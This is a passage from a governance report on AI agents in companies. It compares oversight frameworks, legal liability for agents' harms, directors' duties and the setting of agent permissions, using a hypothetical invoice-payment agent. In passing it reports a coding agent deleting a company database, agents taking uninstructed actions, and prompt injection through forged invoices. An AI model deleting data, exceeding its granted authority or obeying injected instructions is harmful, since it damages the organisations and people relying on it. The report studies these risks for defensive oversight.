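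Shariff has not yet tested the method, though a pilot is planned. Mapping employees' communications would raise privacy questions, and a company couldn't tell from a high score whether to change the documents or the practice. But the interviews are cheap. Before deploying the invoice agent, a company could ask its clerks who decides on a disputed invoice and compare their answers with the permission list.

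### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Legal force | Demands on boards | Demands on auditors | Agent-specific controls | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Voluntary guidance | Set goals, permitted uses and escalation routes | Regular audits, with no named owner | Agent identities, tool limits, gradual release | 15 case studies, mostly from companies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | Top management sets policy and reviews results | Internal audits; certification is optional | No runtime model for agents | Certificates show conformity, not fewer failures |
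| NIST's framework and agent work | Voluntary | Assign responsibility for AI risk | No certification scheme | Incident practices; drafts on attacks and identity | No outcome data |
| OCC | Guide for bank examiners | Governance and accountability | Internal audit and independent challenge | Illustrative risk tiers | Too recent to show any |
| Governance Institute of Australia | Voluntary advice | Show that agents' actions were reasonable and lawful | Mainly addresses directors and governance staff | Measures for piloting and deployment | A case study |
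| Koch and Wellbrock | Research proposal | Settle rules that need human judgement | Check the record behind each risky action | Live checks and a minimum record | Worked example only |
| Shariff | Research proposal | Share ownership across business, technical and governance functions | Compare documented with actual decisions | Check authority before delegating it | Untested |

### Do the frameworks reduce harm?

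Nobody appears to have shown that organisations following these frameworks have fewer agent failures than others. Critics can fairly call the frameworks good intentions supported by companies' own accounts. The before-and-after figures in IMDA's case studies measure savings. Dayos, which sorts IT requests into risk tiers, cut its annual licence costs by $121,000, and Cyber Sierra cut a questionnaire task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. No case compares errors or incidents before and after a company added a control. IMDA also invites further cases as examples of responsible deployment, so companies have little reason to submit failures.

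Two of the cases come closer to providing evidence. At City Developments, a Singapore property company, an outside consultancy used seven accounts to try to extract data that each user was not entitled to see. In a trial that Google ran with Singapore government agencies, an agent filling in applications for social assistance often included personal details that the forms did not need. Tests like these can show whether a control works on a particular agent, but they show little about the framework as a whole.

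The evidence for individual controls is better. Koch and Wellbrock cite a 2026 experiment, ToolSafe, in which checking each step before the agent acted reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average. That result comes from benchmarks, so the reduction in a real accounts department could be quite different. The proposed replacements for the official frameworks have no better record than the frameworks themselves. Cheng and colleagues say their use case is an illustration and not an empirical evaluation.

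Outcome data would also be hard to collect. Suppose the invented company sends half its invoices through a new control, and the error rate without it is 0.03%, as in the earlier example. To detect a halving of that rate, the company would need about 157,000 invoices in each group (at 5% significance and 80% power, with independent errors). That would take nearly eight months, which is feasible. But for a disaster that happens once in ten million invoices, each group would need about 470 million, and the trial would last almost 2,000 years. Finding out whether a framework prevents rare disasters would therefore require data from many organisations, and even then, adopters might have fewer disasters only because they were more careful companies to begin with.

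Defenders of the frameworks reply that shared criteria have to come before outcome data. April Chin, who co-leads the AI testing firm Resaro, makes a version of this argument in MDDI's launch statement, crediting the framework with laying foundations for agent assurance. Her firm has a commercial interest in assurance, but the argument is sound, because organisations can't pool their incident data until they agree on what counts as an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. The PocketOS deletion seems to qualify. A payment that a fraudster obtains through prompt injection would not, because an adversary directed it, so a company would have to count it separately.

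The reply justifies publishing criteria early, but not treating a company that follows them as safe. Many of IMDA's recommendations are also too loose to serve as criteria until someone makes them specific. For example, IMDA includes payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. Requiring approval for every invoice would put the company's clerks back to more than 1,300 hours of approvals a month. The company has to choose a threshold and write a checkable rule, such as "no payment above £10,000 leaves without a clerk's prior approval". An auditor can then test whether the rule was followed in March, and the company can find out whether the clerks caught any wrong payments.

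## Who answers in law when an agent causes harm?

An AI agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. Anyone who wants compensation for what it did has to claim against a person or a company, and the deployer is usually the easiest to find. Regulators' penalties and directors' personal duties are separate from these claims.

### Knowledge, control and foreseeability

The law usually holds people responsible for risks that they knew about, or should have known about, and could control. Reed and colleagues argue that agents make both conditions harder to meet. The deployer lets the agent decide how to carry out a task (its "solution autonomy"), so nobody at the company chooses the steps that cause the harm. Suppliers may also keep the model's known faults confidential.

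This matters most in negligence, the part of the law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar A. D. Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent or explainable. If so, a company could become less answerable for its decisions by handing more of them to software.

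However, a claimant usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. When PocketOS's coding agent deleted the database, the Replit case was already nine months old, so people in the industry could foresee that an agent with broad access might do such a thing. Each well-publicised incident makes it harder for the next company to argue that a similar one was unforeseeable.

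Foreseeability also gives companies a reason not to monitor their agents too closely. Reed and colleagues point out that a company with minimal monitoring can plausibly plead ignorance, while one that monitors carefully creates evidence of what it knew. The claimant can reply that a careful company would have monitored the agent, but that is harder to prove than a warning in the company's own files.

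### How existing law reaches the deployer

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

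The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He did not hold the airline automatically liable for whatever the chatbot produced. The airline had given him no information about what kind of system it was. A deployer with good testing records would have had more evidence for its defence.

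California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or show that someone else was partly at fault. A company can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, but not that the agent acted alone. Both arguments may rest on much the same evidence, and courts will have to separate them.

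English law has no equivalent statute. The closest thing to an authoritative account is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by leading technology barristers and published in July 2026. It isn't binding, and few cases have yet tested it. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It thinks careless users and the developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable than the developers of general-purpose models.

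English law has a gap that affects companies replacing staff with agents. Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for a clerk's careless act at work, even if it chose, trained and supervised the clerk well. Whittaker (2026), who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that this rule can't apply to an AI system because the system is not a legal person. If an agent makes the clerk's mistake, a claimant in negligence has to show that people were careless, perhaps in how they tested or supervised the agent. Some victims could therefore be worse off than if a clerk had made the mistake.

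One exception is a duty that a company cannot legally delegate, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that a company with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes, even if it used the system carefully. The taskforce also sees no reason in principle why courts could not relax the usual test of causation when several parties' breaches contribute to one harm. The claimant might then have to show only that a party "materially contributed to the damage". This would help claimants when a weak model, a poor integration and a careless deployer all played a part.

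### When a claimant can reach the supplier

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in California, tests whether people can sue the software's supplier instead of its deployer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every one rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

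His case depends on an older meaning of "agent": a person or company that acts for another and under the other's control. American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that Judge Rita Lin let part of the case continue in July 2024 because Workday's software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral process disadvantages a protected group.

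Control is the difficult part of this theory, because employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang replies that an unused right of control is still control, and that employers can audit the results, override a rejection, change the settings or end the contract. This reading of the law is plausible, but it stretches the idea of control quite far, because an employer that can cancel a service may not know how to correct it.

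In May 2025 Lin issued an *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, which lets applicants pursue the age claims together. Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On June 22, 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss recent additions to the lawsuit. One is a claim that the software rejects people over "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday then failed to get permission for an early appeal.

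None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminated. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions. Law360 also reports a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the applicants will have to make their case without that data. A supplier that loses may try to recover its losses from its customers, and Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of disputes over who must indemnify whom. The agency theory rests on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it would not automatically help someone who lost money because of an invoice agent.

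The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants another way to hold the supplier liable. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including AI and other software (Covington, 2025), whether or not they were careless. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the new rules apply only to products that reach the EU market or enter service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. A vendor that replaces the model inside an existing agent may therefore need to check which rules apply.

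The directive covers only certain kinds of damage. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists personal injury and damage to property that people use both privately and for work. A company whose agent pays the wrong account has suffered neither, so it will have to rely on its contracts. In England, even an injured person may be unable to claim under strict product liability, which, according to Whittaker, currently covers AI there only inside physical products such as robots. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that limit.

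### Who should bear the loss?

One position is that the deployer alone should pay. The deployer chose to use the agent, set its permissions and takes the savings, and an injured outsider can identify it without investigating a supply chain. But suppliers then have less reason to fix faults that only they can find. Suppose one fault in a model costs each of 1,000 deployers £6,000. The total loss is £6 million, but no single deployer has a good reason to spend £100,000 tracing the cause. The developer could trace it once for everyone, and is more likely to do so if it bears some of the loss.

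Reed and colleagues prefer to allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge and control, and its ability to prevent harm. They write mainly about regulation and would keep the user primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal would put more duties on large suppliers like Microsoft, so the funding doesn't obviously explain the conclusion.

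Dividing responsibility this way gives each company a reason to fix what it can. It also makes claims slow and expensive, because the evidence is spread among companies with an interest in withholding it. Sometimes every company made a reasonable choice and the harm came from how those choices combined. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes a partial solution, in which the deployer is liable to the claimant first and then seeks a contribution from the developer. The claimant doesn't have to argue over each company's share, but the deployer still has to prove what the developer did wrong.

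Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. This is attractive when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted as it did, and the producer can spread the cost of accidents across its customers through its prices. But it is hard to decide what counts as a defect. If the invoice agent makes 12 wrong payments in 40,000 and clerks would have made 30, each wrong payment might be a defect, or the agent might be considered sound because it did better than the clerks. Reed and colleagues suggest judging an AI system by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. That standard is easy to understand, but applying it requires knowing how often the clerks were wrong, and few companies recorded that before they bought an agent.

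When an agent harms someone outside the organisation, the most workable arrangement is probably for the deployer to compensate them first and then recover a share from its suppliers, with strict liability for physical injury. EU law is moving roughly in that direction, although the EU has dropped a separate proposed directive on AI liability.

### What contracts and insurance can shift

The companies in a supply chain can settle most of these questions between themselves, and the taskforce expects them to allocate liability mainly through contracts. A contract can require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses, promise a level of performance, or agree to cover the buyer's losses from a particular event (an indemnity). Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist such terms for agents, because an agent's unwanted actions are hard to predict. Regulators can strengthen the buyer's position.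 When Britain's financial regulator required firms to obtain certain commitments from outsourcing providers, the providers began offering special terms for financial firms.

A cap on the supplier's liability often matters more than the promises that come before it in the contract. Suppose the invented company pays £5,000 a month for its invoice agent, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, or £60,000. If a fault sends £300,000 to the wrong accounts, the company bears at least £240,000 of the loss, even if it proves that the supplier was entirely to blame. The company should check whether the cap applies to each incident or to the whole year, and limit how much the agent can pay out before someone reviews the payments.

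A contract between a supplier and a deployer does not bind outsiders. If an agent injures a visitor or misleads a customer, that person can still sue the deployer, even if the supplier has agreed to reimburse the deployer. That indemnity is also worth only what the supplier can pay. Reed Smith points out that, under the EU directive, companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability for software defects.

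Insurance doesn't change who is legally responsible for an agent's mistake, and whether it covers any of the loss depends on the policy's wording. Cover for payment fraud may require that a criminal deceived an employee, and an insurer could argue that software is not an employee. An exclusion for losses arising from AI could remove cover for a payment that the insurer would have reimbursed if a clerk had made it. Before giving an agent access to a bank account, a company should describe the arrangement to its insurer and get a written answer on both points. Even a generous policy has a limit and an excess, and the insurer may refuse a claim if the company didn't operate the controls it described when it bought the cover.

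### A forged invoice

Suppose the invented company orders 30 desks at £300 each, and all 30 arrive. A fraudster who has learned of the order sends a £9,000 invoice in the supplier's name but with a different bank account. The quantities and prices match the order and the delivery record, and the amount is below the £10,000 threshold for a clerk's approval, so the invoice agent pays it. The real invoice arrives a week later.

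Under English law the company will normally still owe the supplier £9,000, because paying a fraudster does not settle a debt to someone else. The supplier doesn't have to prove negligence, and the agent's involvement doesn't affect the debt. Once the company pays the supplier, it will have paid for the desks twice, and the remaining question is whether it can recover the extra £9,000 from anyone.

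| Claim | Basis | Facts that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Desk supplier against the company | Unpaid debt | Whether the supplier helped cause the mistake, for example by confirming the false account |
| Company against the fraudster | Fraud | Whether anyone can find the fraudster and the money |
| Company against its bank | Banking contract | Whether the bank followed a valid instruction, and how soon the company reported the fraud |
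| Company against the provider of the invoice agent | Contract | What the provider promised about checking bank details, who configured the check, and the cap |
| Company against the model developer | Negligence, if they have no contract | Whether the developer owed the company a duty, and whether it could have prevented the misuse |
| Company against its insurer | Insurance policy | Whether the policy requires a deceived employee or excludes AI |

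The claim against the provider is the most promising if the fraudster has disappeared. If the provider promised that the agent would compare every invoice with the bank details on file, and the agent did not, the company has a good claim up to the cap. If the company switched that check off to reduce referrals, its claim is much weaker. If both were at fault, a court may reduce the damages, which Freshfields notes is particularly likely in a commercial setting.

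The company would struggle to recover its loss from the model developer. CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that English negligence law generally compensates purely financial loss only where the parties have a "special relationship", and a company that bought its agent from someone else may have had no dealings with the developer. A criminal's independent decision also tends to break the chain of causation. According to Freshfields, the exceptions are cases where the AI system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or where the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse. If the forged PDF had contained hidden instructions, the company could point out that prompt injection is a well-known attack. But the same argument would count against the company, because it let the agent make payments based on outsiders' documents.

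Much would therefore depend on which precautions were reasonable. A simple one is to hold any payment to a new account until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. If 1% of the 40,000 monthly invoices showed new bank details, and each call took five minutes, the check would take about 33 hours a month. A company that had considered the check and rejected it would need a good explanation. To prove its case against the provider, the company would also need the agent's trace, the settings in force that day and the bank details then on file. Without these records, the company may be unable to show whether the agent skipped the check or someone had turned it off.

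## What must a board decide, and what must it be told?

When an agent causes harm, the company usually pays, rather than its directors. But directors owe their company a duty to oversee what it does, and a court can hold them personally liable if they fail badly enough. The threshold for liability depends on which country's law applies.

### Delaware's oversight duty

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors' duty of oversight is named after *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), a Court of Chancery case about a healthcare company whose staff had allegedly paid for patient referrals. The state's Supreme Court set out two ways for directors to breach the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). They can completely fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or they can set them up and then consciously fail to monitor them.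 Either way, the claimant has to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

Bad faith is much harder to prove than carelessness. In *Stone v. Ritter*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Its controls were clearly inadequate, but the shareholders lost because a compliance officer had briefed the board every year and a board committee had reviewed the programme every quarter. Justice Holland criticised the shareholders for equating "a bad outcome with bad faith".

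In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a shareholder's claim proceed after listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no process for discussing food safety and no protocol for receiving safety reports. The court also rejected the defence that government inspections made monitoring by the board unnecessary. By the same reasoning, a certificate for a company's AI management system would not replace reports to its board.

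Two rounds of litigation against Boeing show how much difference a reporting system makes. The first followed the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that those claims survived because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. After a settlement, Boeing had an independent safety committee, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and safety on the agenda of every board meeting. In January 2024 a door plug came off one of its aircraft in flight, and shareholders sued again, arguing that the board's own safety reports were warnings it had ignored.

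The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed that claim in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). As Debevoise summarises the test, a report is a "red flag" only if it reaches the directors, clearly signals illegality or impending serious harm to the company, is consciously ignored and is closely connected to the harm that follows. The judge did not want thorough reporting to become evidence of disloyalty. The ruling partly offsets the incentive that negligence law gives a company to avoid learning about its agent's faults, because directors are safer if they have asked for the bad news and acted on it. However, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the ruling as narrower than other recent ones, so another judge may be less generous to directors.

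No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The closest comparison is probably the case over the cyberattack on SolarWinds, a software company. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* notes that the court accepted that cybersecurity is critical for online service providers, but the court still dismissed the claim.

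The hypothetical invoice agent would rarely matter as much to its company as food safety does to an ice cream maker. Twelve wrong payments a month would not support a claim. But if the directors learned that the agent was illegally paying suppliers under sanctions and that nobody was checking, and they left it running, they would probably be in breach of their duty. The finance director might be too, because a ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to executives within their own areas (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

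### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australian directors can breach their duty without acting in bad faith. Section 180 of the Corporations Act requires them to act with the care and diligence that a reasonable person would exercise in the same position at the same company. The corporate regulator, ASIC, can ask a court to penalise directors who fall short, so enforcement does not depend on shareholders. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm MinterEllison, says this duty applies "squarely" to the governance of AI agents.

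*ASIC v Healey* (2011) is the best-known warning for directors who rely on others. The directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, had approved accounts that classified well over A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the external auditor had also missed the error, but the court found the directors in breach because they should have read and understood the accounts themselves. A board that gave the invoice agent access to the bank account without asking how much money the agent could lose might be in a similar position. If its directors had asked, considered the answer and made a rational decision in good faith, the business judgement rule would normally protect them even if the agent later lost money.

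In the UK, the most specific requirement is Provision 29 of the Corporate Governance Code, which applies to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026. The board of a listed company must declare in the annual report whether its material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. It must also describe any that were ineffective and what the company is doing about them. The board decides which controls are material, and Financial Reporting Council guidance mentions controls over new technologies such as AI as candidates.

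Suppose the invented company is listed in London, its year ends on December 31, and its board treats the phone check on new bank details as a material control. If clerks stopped making the calls in November and had not resumed by year end, the board should disclose the failure even if no fraudster took advantage. If they resumed in mid-December, the declaration could be clean, because it covers only December 31. The Code works by "comply or explain", so a company may omit the declaration if it explains why. Omitting it without explanation would breach the listing rules. Directors who knowingly approved a false declaration would risk breaching their legal duties.

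### What the board should decide itself

None of these duties requires a board to approve every agent. The Governance Institute of Australia recommends that boards and executives approve a statement of authority for each one, covering the decisions it may make, its financial limits and the matters that people must decide. A company with hundreds of agents would need to divide that work. The board could approve the statements for agents capable of causing a loss it considers intolerable, and leave the others to executives, under tiers of authority that it has agreed. It should keep six decisions for itself:

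- Permitted and forbidden uses. Evans and colleagues suggest "bright lines" for things an agent must never do alone, such as taking actions that affect vulnerable people. The invoice agent may pay suppliers with a purchase order, but may never change a supplier's bank details.
- Risk appetite. The board accepts up to £10,000 a month in unrecovered wrong payments.
- Intolerable losses. No single failure may cost more than £500,000, because a larger loss could leave the company unable to pay its staff.
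- Who may grant authority. Only the finance director may give an agent the power to pay, and only within the board's limits.
- Who may stop an agent. Any accounts supervisor may stop the invoice agent without asking permission, and only the finance director may restart it.
- When matters return to the board. The directors meet within 24 hours of a loss above £100,000, and they must approve any new type of payment.

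The two loss limits need different calculations. Having clerks approve all 40,000 payments would cost about £33,000 a month at £25 an hour, so the agent can lose £10,000 and still be worthwhile. The £500,000 limit depends on how much cash the company has, and no saving would justify exceeding it.

A board can easily overlook the decision about who may grant authority to agents, because it looks administrative. Shariff argues that agents move power within an organisation to whoever sets their goals and permissions. An engineer who raises the invoice agent's payment limit from £10,000 to £50,000 has changed who controls the company's money, even if nobody's job title changes. IMDA adds that some risk always remains after controls are in place, and that the organisation must decide whether it can accept that risk. The board should make that decision for agents that could cause an intolerable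 loss, because an executive whose budget depends on the savings has a reason to underestimate the risk.

### Who does the rest

A board committee can examine the reports in more detail than the full board can. The audit committee already oversees payments and financial controls, so it is the natural choice for the invoice agent. A separate AI committee makes more sense where agents run a large part of the business. The chosen committee's terms of reference should include this work, because otherwise each committee may assume that another is doing it.

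Executives choose the agents, run them within the board's limits and answer for the results. Each agent needs one named owner, in this case the finance director. IMDA's illustration of the roles groups board members and executives together as "key decision makers", so a company that follows it still has to separate those who set the limits from those who work within them.

The risk team challenges the owner's assessment, proposes thresholds and checks the figures before they reach the committee. It should not approve the deployment, because it would later have to criticise its own decision. The security team tries to break the agent, controls its passwords and runs drills for stopping it. Internal audit checks that everyone else is doing this work and that the board's figures are correct, and reports directly to the committee. The Governance Institute of Australia wants internal auditors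 to treat agents as a matter of governance as well as IT. For the invoice agent, they would check both who granted its authority and how its software behaves.

### A one-page report for the invoice agent

The committee could receive a page like this every month, and the full board every quarter. All the figures are invented.

| Indicator | March | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments found | 12 of 40,000 | More than 20 | The accounts department finds the cause within five days and tells the committee |
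| Unrecovered losses | £4,100 | More than £10,000 | The finance director lowers the agent's payment limit and tells the committee |
| Payments above £10,000 without a clerk's prior approval | 0 | 1 | A supervisor stops the agent; internal audit investigates |
| Payments to new bank accounts without a phone check | 0 of 400 | 1 | A supervisor stops payments to new accounts the same day |
| Clerks' median time to approve a payment | 25 seconds | Less than 30 seconds | The risk team repeats a sample of the approvals |
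| Proposed payments that clerks reject or change | 3% | Less than 1% | The risk team repeats a sample of the approvals |
| Extra time small suppliers wait for payment | 1 day | More than 3 days | The risk team reviews the agent's referrals |
| Time taken to stop the agent in a drill | 6 minutes | More than 15 minutes | The finance director halves the daily payment limit until a drill succeeds |
| Changes to the agent that went live without review | 0 of 2 | 1 | Engineers restore the previous version |

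A threshold should be high enough that ordinary variation seldom crosses it. If the agent makes an average of 12 detectable errors a month, and the errors are independent, chance alone would produce a month with more than 20 about once in seven years. A month with 21 therefore probably has a cause worth finding. Where the threshold is 1, software or a fixed procedure should prevent the event altogether, so a single case shows that the control has failed, even if it did no harm.

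In March one indicator crossed its threshold when clerks took a median of 25 seconds to approve a payment. IMDA warns that short response times may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue, and gives a similar warning about low override rates. But the clerks may have become quicker with practice, and they still rejected or changed 3% of payments. The risk team therefore repeats a sample of the approvals before anyone changes the process.

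The stopping time needs a spending limit to go with it. If the agent spreads its work evenly over 22 eight-hour days, it handles about 57 invoices in 15 minutes, which may be tolerable. A malfunctioning agent can work much faster. The accounting agent that Churchill described made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, a rate of at least 3,750 in 15 minutes.

The page should also name the person who checked each figure and explain how the company finds wrong payments. Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that companies increasingly use AI for the compliance monitoring and anomaly detection that boards depend on. If the invented company used a second agent built on the same model to look for wrong payments, both agents might misread the same delivery notes, and the board would see a count of zero despite the errors.

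The minutes matter too. According to Debevoise, it helped Boeing's directors that the company had recorded the diagnosis, the person responsible and the response, as well as the risk. The March minutes might record that the committee discussed the 25-second approvals and that the head of risk will repeat 200 of them, with results due in April.

### Ten questions for a director

Several of these questions draw on lists from the Governance Institute of Australia and from Evans and colleagues. A poor answer often describes an intention or a document when the director asked for a fact.

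1. Which agents do we have, including those inside our suppliers' software and those that staff set up themselves? A poor answer is "IT has a list of the approved ones."
2. How much could this agent lose before somebody stopped it? "It has never lost much" describes the past and gives no limit.
3. What must it never do, and what prevents it? "Its instructions forbid it" is a poor answer, because Replit's agent had instructions too.
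4. Who is accountable for it? "The AI working group" is not a person.
5. Who could stop it tonight, and when did they last practise? "The vendor has a helpline" suggests that nobody in the company can.
6. How do we know its error rate? "Complaints are down" leaves out suppliers who were paid too much and kept quiet.
7. Do the people who approve its actions really check them? "A human signs off every large payment" doesn't answer the question.
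8. What has changed since we approved it? "The vendor keeps it up to date" probably means that nobody has reviewed the changes.
9. Which losses would our insurer or supplier cover? "Legal was happy with the contract" doesn't give an amount.
10. How would we manage without it for a month? "We would go back to doing it by hand" is a poor answer if the clerks who knew how have left.

Directors don't need to ask all ten questions at every meeting. The second and fifth are the most useful when time is short, because a good answer to either means that undiscovered faults would do less damage.

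### Are boards ready?

The available surveys do not show how well boards oversee agents. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026), a World Economic Forum article, reports that 49% of directors are reviewing which board decisions should remain with people, while nearly half of public companies have not yet formally enabled AI in board work. These figures concern directors' own use of AI, and a board could use AI skilfully to summarise papers without knowing which agents can spend the company's money. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells services to boards.

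Lawyers at Alston & Bird claim in Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap* that most companies that have adopted AI lack both governance structures to match and directors who know enough to oversee it. This is plausible, but the firm advises boards on such problems. In IBM's survey of executives, most organisations left their AI governance policies unchanged after an incident, which suggests that reports to the top do not always lead to action. Directors might have answered differently, though.

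Adoption is easier to measure than oversight. The Governance Institute of Australia cites a McKinsey survey of 200 senior executives in Asia, Europe and North America, in which more than 80% said they were already piloting agents. Boards would learn more from a survey of how many agents at the same companies can make payments, which committee oversees them and when that committee last saw an error rate.

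### Can directors judge technology they do not understand?

Some would object that these reports and questions are pointless because directors can't tell a good answer from a merely confident one, and so would approve whatever the engineers put in front of them. Few directors could explain how a language model works, and even its developers cannot fully explain why it produced a particular output.

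The law does not expect directors to be engineers. Holland quotes the *Caremark* court's view that directors need not "possess detailed information about all aspects of the operation of the enterprise". Evans and colleagues also think boards can govern agents without mastering the mechanics. Directors already oversee drug trials and bridges by asking for specific claims, finding out who tested them and getting advice from someone who doesn't benefit from the answer. A director who knows nothing about language models can still understand a report that the security team tested the agent with 200 forged invoices and it paid three.

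Independent advice has limits. Specialists who understand agents often work for companies that sell agents, or hope to sell the board more advice. An adviser sees only the systems and records that management provides, and the adviser's test results may be out of date once a vendor replaces the model. Directors must also know enough to notice when an adviser has answered an easier question than the one they asked, which is a good reason to have at least one director with technical experience. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on carefully chosen experts, but in the Australian Centro case the directors had an auditor and were still in breach of their duties.

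Even a well-advised board can't prevent every failure. Boeing's directors had a safety committee, relevant expertise and regular reports, which protected them in court, but the door plug still came off during a passenger flight. Where the advice is uncertain, the invented company's board can still limit the possible harm, for example by letting the agent match invoices but not pay them, or by setting a low daily payment limit until someone has tested the most important claims.

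## How should an agent's authority be set and limited?

An organisation gives an agent authority through its tools, permissions and instructions. A board's limits have no effect until someone turns them into those settings. The work has a natural order: register the agent, assess what its actions could do, put each type of action in a tier, grant matching permissions, release the agent in stages, review later changes to it and eventually retire it.

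### A register with named owners

A company can't limit an agent it doesn't know about. An agent register is a central list of every agent, including those still in development or on trial. The consultancy Bain proposes recording each agent's owner, permissions, degree of autonomy, life-cycle stage and permitted models. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds the agent's purpose and risk classification, and proposes preventing an agent from running if its entry lacks an owner, a purpose or a risk classification.

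An agent's owner should be a person. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle*, part of a technical standard for Australian government bodies, requires human accountability for agents' decisions, even when an agent makes them over many steps. IMDA would also accept a department, but that is weaker because everyone in it can assume that a colleague is watching.

A register works better when it controls access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends denying access to any agent that isn't on the register and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running. Neither measure will detect an agent that uses an employee's login, because other systems can't distinguish it from the employee. The company therefore also needs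 a rule that agents never use a person's login.

### Assessing actions and putting them in tiers

IMDA's factors for impact and likelihood are easier to apply to one type of action than to a whole agent, since the same agent may take both harmless and dangerous actions. To find the dangerous ones, IMDA suggests taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through a system. For the hypothetical invoice agent, the map would start with the supplier's PDF. If text from the PDF can reach the payment tool without being checked, an outsider may be able to influence a payment.

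Dayos, the Singapore automation company that replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent, scored each type of request on three questions before the agent went live. How bad would a mistake be? Could someone undo it? Could a person realistically review each step? The scores produced three tiers:

- Tier 1, 60% of tickets, covers password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who asked for help confirms it, and no engineer takes part. A reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks.
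- Tier 2, 30% of tickets, includes failed connections between systems and changes to the chart of accounts. The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve.
- Tier 3, 10% of tickets, covers security changes, permission changes and releases of live software. The agent doesn't touch these.

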